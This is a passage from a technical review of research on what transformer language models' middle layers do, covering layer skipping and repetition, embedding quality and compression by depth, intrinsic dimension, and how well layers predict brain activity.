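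The second stage most closely matches the common claim that middle layers process meaning. To test it, the researchers trained linear probes on Word-in-Context, a task that asks whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell, across model families and sizes. This shows where a word's sense is easiest to read at that word's position, but not where the model computes it. The hypothesis also relies on studies of facts and sentiment by Meng, Geva, Tigges and their colleagues, whose evidence from GPT-2 places much of the computation in layers below the midpoint.

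Lad and colleagues identified the neurons in the last two stages by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the output matrix $W_U$. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

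Lad and colleagues then trained probes on 32 such neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's top prediction. The comparison with the model is a little unfair, because the probe is trained to make one yes-or-no prediction while the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The experiment supports the idea that several neurons contribute to one prediction, but not that they use semantic features, because the ending "-ing" is mostly grammatical.

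For the last stage, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the model made its predictions more certain, and repeating one at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The benchmark improvement is the more useful result because a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, and say that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The stages are therefore best read as describing averages. Their account would still hold if a model finished working out a word's sense in layer 3 for one sentence and layer 8 for another.

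### Are the middle layers unique?

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, seem to contradict the view that middle layers are robust. They conclude that the middle layers are "unique" in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B, but that layers are more interchangeable in DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B.

Chauhan and colleagues had models answer short puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with "True", "False" or "Unknown". The original models performed close to chance, so the team fine-tuned them first. GPT-2 and Gemma then reached 96% accuracy, and DeepSeek-Coder reached 93%.

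Their "layer swap" isn't the one Lad and colleagues used. They replaced the activations after layer $\ell$ with those after layer $k$ and measured the change in the score of the correct answer. Assuming they replaced the residual stream at every position, as their description suggests, the effect depends on which layer comes first:

- If $k < \ell$, the model skips layers $k+1$ to $\ell$.
- If $k > \ell$, the model runs layers $\ell+1$ to $k$ twice.

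If the layers of GPT-2 small are numbered from 1 to 12, replacing the output of layer 8 with the output of layer 4 skips layers 5 to 8, the middle third of the model. Replacing the output of layer 4 with the output of layer 8 runs those four layers twice. Of the 144 possible pairs of source and target layers, 12 change nothing, 11 skip a single layer and 11 repeat one. The other 110 skip or repeat at least two layers.

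The two results are therefore compatible. Lad and colleagues removed one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, while Chauhan and colleagues mostly removed or repeated whole groups. The tasks also differ, because solving a puzzle requires the model to apply a rule to a fact, which predicting the next word in ordinary text rarely requires. The correct answer's score can also fall a long way before the model's top guess changes, so measuring the score can reveal damage that counting top guesses would miss.

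Chauhan and colleagues give these results only as heatmaps, which makes it harder to say how unique the middle layers are. They also report that layers are harder to replace in puzzles with an "if … then" rule than in those with an "all" rule.

In a patching experiment with the same puzzles, Chauhan and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations at the last part of an "if" rule, such as "happy" in "If Dave is nice then he is happy", with those from another rule. In the first layer, this made the model answer according to the new rule in about 50% of cases. By layer 6, counting from 0 (a relative depth of 0.58), the rate had fallen to about 5%. They infer that GPT-2 processes this part of the rule in its first half. By then, attention may already have copied the information to other positions, as it does for facts.

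For "all" rules, the rate was at least about 40% at every layer in all three models. Chauhan and colleagues take this to mean that the models keep returning to the rule. However, patching the rule's position after the last layer can't affect an answer given at the end of the question. If the models answer there, as decoders normally do, the 40% rate at the last layer must come from cases where the unpatched model would have given the same answer.

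### Skipping and shuffling in Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 provides a more direct test of whether middle layers can replace each other. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered blocks of layers around the centre of the 32-layer version, without retraining, and measured its performance on five benchmarks. They list six kinds of change, here from the least to the most harmful:

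| Change to the block | How it works |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All layers receive the same input; the model averages their outputs, feeds the average back in and repeats this |
| Random order | The layers run in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | The layers run from last to first |
| Parallel | As in the first row, but only once |
| Skip | The layers don't run |
| Repeat the centre | Copies of the centre layer replace all the layers |

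Shuffling the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, so the layers still contribute something useful in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space, so each can work with vectors that other layers would normally have changed first. Activations from different middle layers also point in similar directions, unlike those from the first and last few layers.

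Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one did far more harm than skipping them. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers have different functions, but skipping removes the same functions and does less damage. Their follow-up suggests another cause, which is that running one layer many times pushes the vectors away from those that later layers normally receive. The result therefore shows that the layers aren't interchangeable, but not how much their functions differ.

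Sun and colleagues also skipped layers in the 40-layer and 80-layer versions of Llama 2. When they removed the same fraction of layers, performance declined similarly in all three sizes. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially when its layers were reordered.

### How many layers can a model lose?

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the largest block of neighbouring layers that a model can do without. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the vectors before and after it at the last token $T$ of a text:

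$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell(T)\cdot h_{\ell+n}(T)}{\lVert h_\ell(T)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}(T)\rVert}\right)$$

The distance $d$ is the angle between the two vectors, scaled so that opposite directions give 1. A small $d$ means that the block barely changes the vector's direction. They removed the block with the smallest average $d$ and, in most experiments, briefly retrained the remaining layers to repair the mismatch caused by the removal.

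Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions, stayed nearly flat as the block of removed layers grew, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after removing about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Larger and deeper models were generally more robust.

The removable layers were mostly in the later part of the model, though they never included the last one. But in an 80-layer model, any 40 neighbouring layers include at least 13 from the middle third. Llama 2 70B can therefore lose roughly half of its middle third and still answer most of the MMLU questions it could answer before. Gromov and colleagues infer that either training makes poor use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge. The second explanation fits the evidence that GPT-2 XL adds information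 about the subject of a fact mainly in its lower half.

These experiments may understate how much the removed layers do. The angle $d$ measures changes to the whole vector, so it could be small even when a block writes the sense of a word in a direction that makes up only a small part of that vector. Multiple-choice questions also require only that the right option scores higher than three others. On ordinary text, the retrained models' predictions got steadily worse with each layer removed.

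### Reasoning fails before recall

Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning harmed performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that require a written solution. Sun and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K and a set of science questions fell fastest under most changes to the layers. In one example, Llama 2 with its middle layers run in parallel set up the right calculation for the price of some shorts, $16.50 \times 3$, but gave the result as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

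In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Removing certain layers, which differed between models, sharply lowered scores for mathematics and programming but left the models' summaries of news articles largely stable.

Checking only the first token of the answer to questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" tests whether a model with layers removed has lost arithmetic itself or only the ability to write a long solution. In Llama, removing layers near the middle greatly reduced accuracy on 200 such questions. In Qwen, removing layer 23 made unbalanced parentheses much more common in the code it wrote. Some layers therefore do specific work that other layers can't take over, but in these cases the work is arithmetic and syntax.

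Retraining helped much more with multiple choice than with reasoning. With a quarter of its layers removed and after retraining on the intact model's answers, Llama kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks and 63% on tasks that require writing. Even when Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of a pruned Llama on GSM8K math problems, its accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

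Studies disagree about which tasks test meaning and which test reasoning, so their results don't simply show that meaning survives and reasoning doesn't. On HellaSwag, a benchmark on which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, Sun and colleagues found performance fairly robust, while Gromov and colleagues found that any pruning harmed it. The former class it as a semantic task and the latter as a reasoning task. The more consistent difference is between choosing from given answers and producing a correct sequence of steps, where one error can spoil the result.

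### Running middle layers twice

Repeating some of a model's layers can also improve its performance. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice in a row, without retraining, improves accuracy on questions from six domains of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These layers are just above the midpoint of the 36-layer model. Skipping layers after layer 25 had little effect, while mixing layers from before and after layer 6 made accuracy collapse.

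This is compatible with the bad result for repetition in Llama 2, where copies of the centre layer replaced its neighbours. Here, every layer still runs in its usual order and a few run again. But Sun and colleagues also tried running layers of Llama 2 two or three times without removing any, and this never improved on the original model. The gain may therefore depend on the model and on the choice of block. With many possible blocks, the best one can also score well partly by chance.

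If the gain also appears on new questions, it suggests that these layers refine a representation and that a second pass refines it further. It doesn't show that they refine meaning in particular, because the MMLU-Pro questions test both knowledge and reasoning.

### Why losing one layer can matter so little

Suppose that layers 5 to 8 of GPT-2 small each add one unit of the riverside sense to the vector for "bank", and that later layers use the right sense whenever the total is at least two. Deleting any one of the four leaves three units, so the output doesn't change. Deleting three leaves one unit, and the model fails. In this invented case, the middle third of the model adds all the information about which sense is meant, yet deleting any one of its layers has no more effect than deleting a layer that does nothing.

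The example also shows why a model can lose many layers with little effect and then fail suddenly, as on MMLU. Gromov and colleagues give a more general explanation. If layer $\ell$ changes its input only slightly, then $h_\ell \approx h_{\ell-1}$, and layer $\ell+1$ receives nearly the same vector with or without layer $\ell$. Small errors still accumulate through later layers, which is one reason early deletions tend to do more damage than late ones.

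Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the residual stream, which lets a model reach the same prediction through several paths across its layers. If two middle layers can each use "river" to determine the meaning of "bank", removing either one has little effect on the prediction.

Later layers may also compensate for a removed layer, which researchers call self-repair. For example, a late attention head might add little when an earlier layer has already supplied the answer, but more when that layer is missing. Deleting the earlier layer then measures only the part of its contribution that later layers don't replace, so a layer that contributes to every normal prediction can look almost unnecessary.

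## Do middle layers give the best representation of a text?

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, so a search engine or classifier can compare texts by comparing their vectors. One can take an embedding from any layer of a language model, for example by averaging the layer's vectors over all token positions. Intermediate layers often give better embeddings than the last layer, but studies disagree about whether the best ones come from the middle of the model or from just below the top. Most of the evidence comes from models newer than GPT-2, and it concerns what information one can extract from a layer, not what the layer computes.

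### Intermediate layers against the last layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included decoders from the Pythia and Llama 3 families, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent mechanism in place of attention. There were ten tasks on classifying texts, nine on rating the similarity of two sentences, six on clustering texts, four on ranking candidate texts, and three on deciding whether two texts match.

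In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the model's training task, such as predicting the next token.

Comparing the best intermediate layer with the last one favours the intermediate layers. If the scores of a model's 24 layers differed only by chance, the best of the first 23 would beat the last one 96% of the time. A gap of 16 points is too large to explain this way, but a gap of 2 points is much weaker evidence. In a conference talk on the paper, Skean advised users to test layers at 20% to 70% of a model's depth. That range covers half the model, so the advice doesn't depend on the best layer being at the centre.

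### What compression means

Skean and colleagues connect the good embeddings to what they call compression. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors of one text at one layer, and let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, from largest to smallest. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the share $p_i$ of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one direction. The matrix entropy, in the version they typically use, is

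$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If four token vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, each direction accounts for 0.25 of the total squared length and the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four tokens. If all four point in the same direction, the entropy is zero. "Compression" here means that a few directions account for most of the squared length, not that the model has summarised the text.

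Skean and colleagues call this measure prompt entropy when the rows are the tokens of one text, and dataset entropy when each row is the average vector of a different text.

In Pythia 410M, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. It stays high throughout BERT and changes little with depth in Mamba. Skean and colleagues compared Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found a deeper dip in the larger ones. The dip also deepens during training, while the first layers change little after an early phase. For these comparisons of size and training stage, they report entropy and similar measures but not task scores, so it is unclear whether the advantage of the middle layers grows too.

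One hypothesis is that the middle layers of a decoder discard unimportant detail and keep what matters, which makes their vectors good embeddings. In Pythia 410M, entropy and several related measures correlate with task scores across layers. But the model has only 24 layers, and any two measures that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate.

In the paper's own comparison of architectures, intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT and Mamba, which compress much less. Compression therefore can't be necessary for the advantage, though it may contribute to it in decoders.

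### One very long vector

The four-token example can also have low entropy because one vector is much longer than the others. If the vectors stay at right angles but the first is 100 times as long as each of the others, its share of the total squared length is $10{,}000/10{,}003$. The entropy then falls from 2 bits to about 0.004, even though the other three vectors are as different from each other as before.

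Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that this is largely what happens in decoders. In the six models they compared most closely, which have 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the vector at the first position grows to 1,000 to 10,000 times its previous length, usually within the first few layers. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations. Prompt entropy drops at the same layer, and the first token becomes an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads begin to direct much of their attention to it. This token is usually a marker with no meaning of its own.

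Their proof that a long vector forces the entropy down is short. Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the token vectors and $\theta_i$ for the angle between $x_i$ and $x_1$. The largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the greatest total squared length that the vectors have along any single direction. It must be at least as large as the total along $x_1$:

$$\lambda_1 \;\ge\; \lVert x_1\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=2}^{T} \lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i \;\ge\; \lVert x_1\rVert^2$$

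The largest share $p_1$ is therefore at least $\lVert x_1\rVert^2 / \sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2$. As the first vector grows, this bound approaches 1, so the entropy approaches zero, whatever the rest of the text contains.

To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds at the first position of Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Intact model | Without that MLP output |
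|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | Falls to 0.02 | Stays at 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads that use the first token as a sink | 85–100% | 0% |
| Length of the first vector, relative to the others | At least 100 times | At most twice |

Some models, including Pythia 410M, develop the long vector in several stages. Removing one stage weakens the compression, and removing all of them eliminates it.

The first position in a decoder can't receive information from later ones, so its long vector is identical for all texts that start with the same marker and carries no information about what they mean. Low prompt entropy is therefore poor evidence that the middle layers extract meaning. The mechanism may also explain why, in an earlier study, GPT-2 XL recalled facts less well when its last token couldn't attend to the first token, whatever that token was.

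*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations arise abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, which makes the model's representations less diverse. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing a model's normalisation can suppress massive activations while the attention sinks remain. The compression therefore seems to come from the massive activations rather than from the attention sinks that usually accompany them.

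Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think that compression helps embeddings. They divide a decoder into three phases. The first 20% of the depth mixes information between tokens, the layers from 20% to 85% compress it, and the rest refine the next-token prediction. When they repeated the 32 MTEB tasks on larger decoders, scores peaked at 25% to 75% of the depth, which they say matches the compression phase. But that phase covers nearly two thirds of the model, so a peak almost anywhere away from the ends would match it. They showed what causes the compression by altering the models, and measuring embedding scores in those altered models would test whether it is useful.

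### A dip at middle depth

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the middle layers. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B, along with two embedding models.

Scores for classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and text-pair matching rose from the early layers, fell or stopped rising at 40% to 60% of the depth, and recovered near the top. They typically peaked in one of the last few layers, though not always the last one. Clustering scores rose unevenly with depth, and scores for ranking candidates were almost the same at every layer.

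A second test used groups of three sentences. The first might describe people near a table with open pizza boxes, the second say the same thing in other words, and the third repeat the first but with the boxes closed. A layer succeeds if the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. Random distances would give a success rate of one in three. Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 such groups, along with 125,000 based on the factual statements that Meng and colleagues had used to test ROME.

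With averaged token vectors, success often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while with the last token's vector it tended to level off there. The embedding models were almost perfect on the factual statements, where the third sentence names a different person or place. They did much worse when only an attribute, such as "open", or a relation, such as "inside", had changed.

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether the middle layers confuse sentences with similar wording because they still represent the exact words. They used a linear probe that identifies the current token at each position. Its accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered later. The wording is therefore hard to read in the middle layers, where the meaning isn't yet easy to read either.

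Their evidence about single words is harder to interpret. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe for 1,000 common word senses also did worse in the middle layers, and it did no better in later layers than in early ones. Lad and colleagues, by contrast, found that a word's sense is easiest to read around the middle, but their task compares two uses of the same word, so identifying the word doesn't help. In the task with 1,000 senses, a probe that identifies the word can predict the word's most common sense. Its scores in the early layers may therefore depend mostly on word identity, and a control task like Hewitt and Liang's could measure how much.

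### Why the two studies disagree

Skean and colleagues and Rizwan and colleagues agree that the last layer is often not the best one. They disagree about where the best one is:

| | Skean and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 12B, two embedding models |
| Tasks | 32, with no retrieval | Clustering and 15 others, three of them retrieval |
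| Best layers | Often around the middle | Usually the last few |

The choice of tasks can explain only part of the difference. Besides clustering, Rizwan and colleagues used 15 tasks, ten of which are also among the 32. The retrieval tasks are new, but classification and sentence similarity showed the same dip.

Model size doesn't seem to explain it either, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found peaks between 25% and 75% of the depth in larger decoders too. Those layers scored 10% to 20% better than early and late ones. The two embedding models peaked late because their developers trained them to produce a useful vector at the last layer. But the four general models of Rizwan and colleagues also tended to peak late.

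Pooling, the method of turning a text's token vectors into a single vector, may matter more. Rizwan and colleagues averaged the token vectors for general models and used the last token's vector for embedding models. Skean and colleagues also averaged the token vectors when they computed dataset entropy. If they did the same for the benchmark, both studies used averages for general models, but they could still differ in whether they included the first token.

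Including the first token's vector when averaging a text's token vectors into an embedding could have a large effect. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and its first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the other 19. Those 19 vectors can turn the average by at most about one degree from the direction of the first. The embeddings of all texts then point in almost the same direction, and only a small part of each embedding distinguishes one text from another. Rankings based on the angles between embeddings could still be right, but they would be more sensitive to rounding and to differences in text length.

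Neither study tests this explanation, and it can't account for all the results. One of the embedding models, which lets every token attend to the whole text, shows a similar valley even though its entropy stays roughly constant with depth. Rizwan and colleagues read this model's embeddings from the last token. The most useful next step would be to run one model on one set of tasks with each kind of pooling, including averages without the first token.

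Even with the same model and questions, the result can also depend on how one reads a layer. On multiple-choice science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that a linear probe did best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth and worse after that. With the logit lens, accuracy on the same questions stayed mostly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth, then rose towards the end. The middle layers probably contain information that a trained probe can use but the logit lens does not reveal.

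### Intrinsic dimension

Another line of work measures the intrinsic dimension of the vectors that represent texts at a given layer. This is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally. A set of 4,096-number vectors has an intrinsic dimension of 1 if they all lie along a curved line.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates this number from distances alone. For each vector, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and assume that the vectors are spread evenly over this small region. In $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside that radius, so the probability that it lies within a smaller distance $r$ is $(r/r_2)^d$. For the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this means

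$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$$

With $N$ vectors, and treating their ratios as independent, the log-likelihood of $d$ is

$$N\ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^N \ln \mu_i$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $N/d = \sum_i \ln\mu_i$, and therefore

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\,(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

The estimated dimension is one divided by the average log ratio of the distances to a point's second and first nearest neighbours. If the average is 0.05, so that the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, the dimension is 20. On a line, the average would be 1. In high dimensions, most of a region's volume is near its edge, so the two nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances.

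Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used GRIDE, a generalised version of this estimator. It compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th nearest neighbours, and is the same as the two-neighbour method when $k = 1$. The nearest neighbours can reflect noise, so they tried several values of $k$ and chose one at which the estimate was stable.

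They studied five 32-layer decoders: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. From each of three text collections, they took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens, in sets of 10,000, and represented each passage by the vector at its last token.

Intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 numbers in each vector. In four of the models, it was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, at relative depths of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT, it was high later, in layers 17 to 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the end.

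The main peak seems to depend on what the model has learned. It is absent in untrained models and grows as Pythia trains. It also largely disappears when a trained model reads text with its tokens in random order. Passages that are neighbours in a model's peak layers are usually not neighbours in its first layer, but they tend to be neighbours in the peak layers of other models.

Probes for meaning and grammar begin to do well at about the same depth. Cheng and colleagues used several of the tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT, including detecting a replaced word and detecting swapped clauses. Accuracy generally came close to its maximum within the peak and then stayed roughly constant. The same happened when they classified film reviews by sentiment and comments by toxicity. Accuracy in detecting particular words fell after the first few layers and often rose again later,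 much as it did for the token probe of Rizwan and colleagues.

These results suggest that in most of these models, abstract information about a text becomes easy to extract in the first half of the layers and remains so in the later ones. They don't support the stronger claim that the middle layers are best.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models whose peak begins earlier predict text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the onset of the peak and the prediction error). The 15 data points behind this correlation come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text. Models from different developers also differ in many other ways, so the correlation is weak evidence that an early peak improves prediction.

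### High dimension and low entropy in the same layers

Some middle layers have both low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension. The two can occur together because prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, while Cheng and colleagues measure intrinsic dimension by comparing one token from each of thousands of texts.

Suppose 10,000 texts all start with the same marker, whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the others. Prompt entropy is then close to zero in each text. The vectors at the last tokens can still vary in 20 independent ways from text to text, which gives an intrinsic dimension of 20. The marker's vector doesn't affect this figure because Cheng and colleagues compare only the last-token vectors.

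Skean and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, strong compression within texts limits how varied the averages of different texts can be. One assumption is that all token vectors have the same length, which is false when the first vector is hundreds of times longer than the rest. The proof therefore doesn't cover this case, which is the main cause of compression in decoders.

Differences in pooling have led to conflicting results here too. In earlier work, Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors and found that semantic information was concentrated between two peaks in intrinsic dimension, where the dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results partly to that averaging and partly to a different kind of classifier.

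### How layers change in 31 models

In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) compared several measures on the same inputs from 30 MTEB tasks. They used 31 models: 13 embedding models built on encoders, 12 embedding models built on decoders, and six general language models.

One measure follows the main directions in which texts differ at each layer. Treating three consecutive layers as the corners of a triangle with area $A$ and sides $a$, $b$ and $c$, they compute the curvature

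$$\kappa = \frac{4A}{abc}$$

This is one divided by the radius of the circle through the three points, so a high value means that the main directions change course sharply. A second measure is the overlap between each text's nearest neighbours in one layer and the next. They compared the average overlap in the last third of the layers with that in the first third:

| Kind of model | Relative depth of the sharpest turn | Late overlap minus early overlap |
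|---|---|---|
| Embedding models built on encoders | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| Embedding models built on decoders | 0.89 | 0.144 |
| General language models | 0.78 | 0.121 |

In both groups of models where a text's nearest neighbours become more stable with depth, the sharpest turn comes well after the middle. For embedding models built on decoders, this fits the steep late rise in scores that Rizwan and colleagues found. In general language models, it may have more to do with preparing the next token. The measures show how much a layer rearranges the texts, but not whether the new arrangement reflects their meaning better.

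Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the measures have practical uses. Among the 25 embedding models, those with a greater distance between the main directions of the first and last layers tended to score higher on MTEB. The stability of neighbours in late layers also helped to identify good models, but it did not reliably indicate which layers could be removed. The only measure that did better than random choice for removing 15% or 20% of the layers compares each layer's grouping of the texts with the last layer's.

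## Which layers best predict brain activity?

Researchers can test a layer by how well it predicts the brain activity of people who hear or read the same text, rather than by how well it predicts labels such as topic or sentiment. In text-only models, the best layers are usually between the first and the last, which many researchers take as a sign that these layers represent meaning. But the best relative depth varies, from the first quarter of one model to about three quarters of the way through another. A study using fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, found almost no differences between the layers of GPT-2 small.

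### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a linear regression from one layer's activations to a recorded brain response. Let $x_\ell(t)$ be layer $\ell$'s vector for word $t$, and $y(t)$ the response that one electrode records around that word. On part of the text, the researchers choose the weights

$$\hat w_\ell = \arg\min_w \sum_{t \in \text{train}} \big(y(t) - w^\top x_\ell(t)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

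where the term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. On the rest of the text, they compute the brain score, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses:

$$r_\ell = \mathrm{corr}_{t \in \text{test}}\big(\hat w_\ell^\top x_\ell(t),\, y(t)\big)$$

Researchers repeat this for every layer and every electrode or brain region. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond to a word, so fMRI studies have to model that delay.

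An encoding model is therefore a probe whose target is brain activity. Like other probes, it can detect information in a layer but can't show where the language model computed it. A high score also doesn't show that the model and the brain process language in the same way.

### What a peak in the middle could mean

The semantic interpretation depends on which brain regions the recordings come from. If a layer predicts activity in regions that people use to understand language, it plausibly encodes some of what those regions encode. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that intermediate layers predict brain activity best because they hold abstract information about words in context, while later layers specialise in predicting the next token.

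Other properties of the text or the analysis could produce high scores. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) cites work by Hadidi and colleagues showing that scores can depend strongly on how researchers extract activations, on signals about a word's position, on the rate of speech, and on whether researchers shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

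Shuffling matters because fMRI signals change slowly, so the response at one moment resembles the response two seconds earlier. If the training set includes the moments just before and after a test moment, the regression can do well by identifying roughly where in the story that moment is. A layer that encodes position clearly would then score well even if it contained nothing about meaning. This can create a peak in the middle layers only if position is easier to decode there than in other layers. The number of dimensions can't directly explain a peak, because it is the same in every layer of a model like GPT-2.

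### GPT-2 XL and electrodes on the brain

Two early studies helped establish GPT-2 as a model for predicting brain activity. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared how well language models predict fMRI and intracranial recordings, and Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) reported that GPT-2's activations predict how well people understand what they hear. Hong and colleagues cite both studies as finding that intermediate layers predict brain activity best. The link with comprehension supports the semantic interpretation, though listeners who pay more attention may both understand more and have more predictable brain responses.

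In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) identify the layer of GPT-2 XL that best predicts brain activity. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. For each layer, they reduced the word vectors to 50 dimensions and used them to predict the neural signal at 161 time points, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after.

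In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, layer 22 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers had the highest average score for predicting brain activity. This layer is in the middle third of the model, at a relative depth of 0.46. The scores are for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, averaged over 46 electrodes and all time points. All 48 layers predicted brain activity well, and early and late layers carried information about it that layer 22 didn't.

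In the inferior frontal gyrus, early layers predicted activity best near the start of a word, and late layers predicted it best some time afterwards. The correlation between layer number and the time of peak prediction accuracy was 0.85. At the front of the temporal lobe, accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds before a word's start for layer 1 and about 400 milliseconds after it for layer 48.

Goldstein and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for this order. Early layers might represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and intermediate layers a mixture. They created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers' vectors. The real layers showed a significantly stronger link between depth and time than the artificial ones.

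This control concerns when each layer's score peaks, not which layer scores highest. Mixing two words could also raise the score, since the brain is probably still processing the previous word when the current one starts. Comparing the scores of the artificial and real middle layers would show how much of the real layers' advantage comes from mixing.

The middle layers also did particularly well in the middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, which is near the early auditory cortex. If their advantage came mainly from meaning, it should be greatest in regions that handle meaning. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that signals from this area are simply less noisy. If so, the size of the advantage in a region reflects the quality of the recording as much as what the layers represent.

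### What 25 fMRI studies found

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that, despite some variation, intermediate layers generally match brain activity better than final layers.

Most of the evidence that middle layers best predict brain activity comes from text models. Kauf and colleagues found that prediction scores peaked in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 XL, and Lei and colleagues found the same in a range of newer models. Oota and colleagues found the best scores in the middle layers in every case they tested. Aw and Toneva studied four encoder-decoder models and never found a peak in the final layer.

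The exceptions mostly involve sound, images or video:

- In Whisper, a speech recognition model, scores rose steadily with depth, possibly because the researchers used only its encoder.
- Two models that process both images and text, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA, matched the brain best in their late or final layers.
- In models of video and audio, scores fell from the early layers to the deeper ones.
- After training on brain recordings, the late layers of speech models matched higher language regions strongly.

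One study of text models also found good matches in both the middle and the final layers.

The review is weaker evidence for a semantic stage in the middle layers than its conclusion suggests. "Intermediate" covers peaks at quite different depths, so studies that support the hypothesis can still differ on which layers best predict brain activity. Some of the supporting evidence also comes from measures other than brain scores. For example, Zada and colleagues measured how similar a model's vectors are across languages, and this similarity peaks about three quarters of the way through multilingual models.

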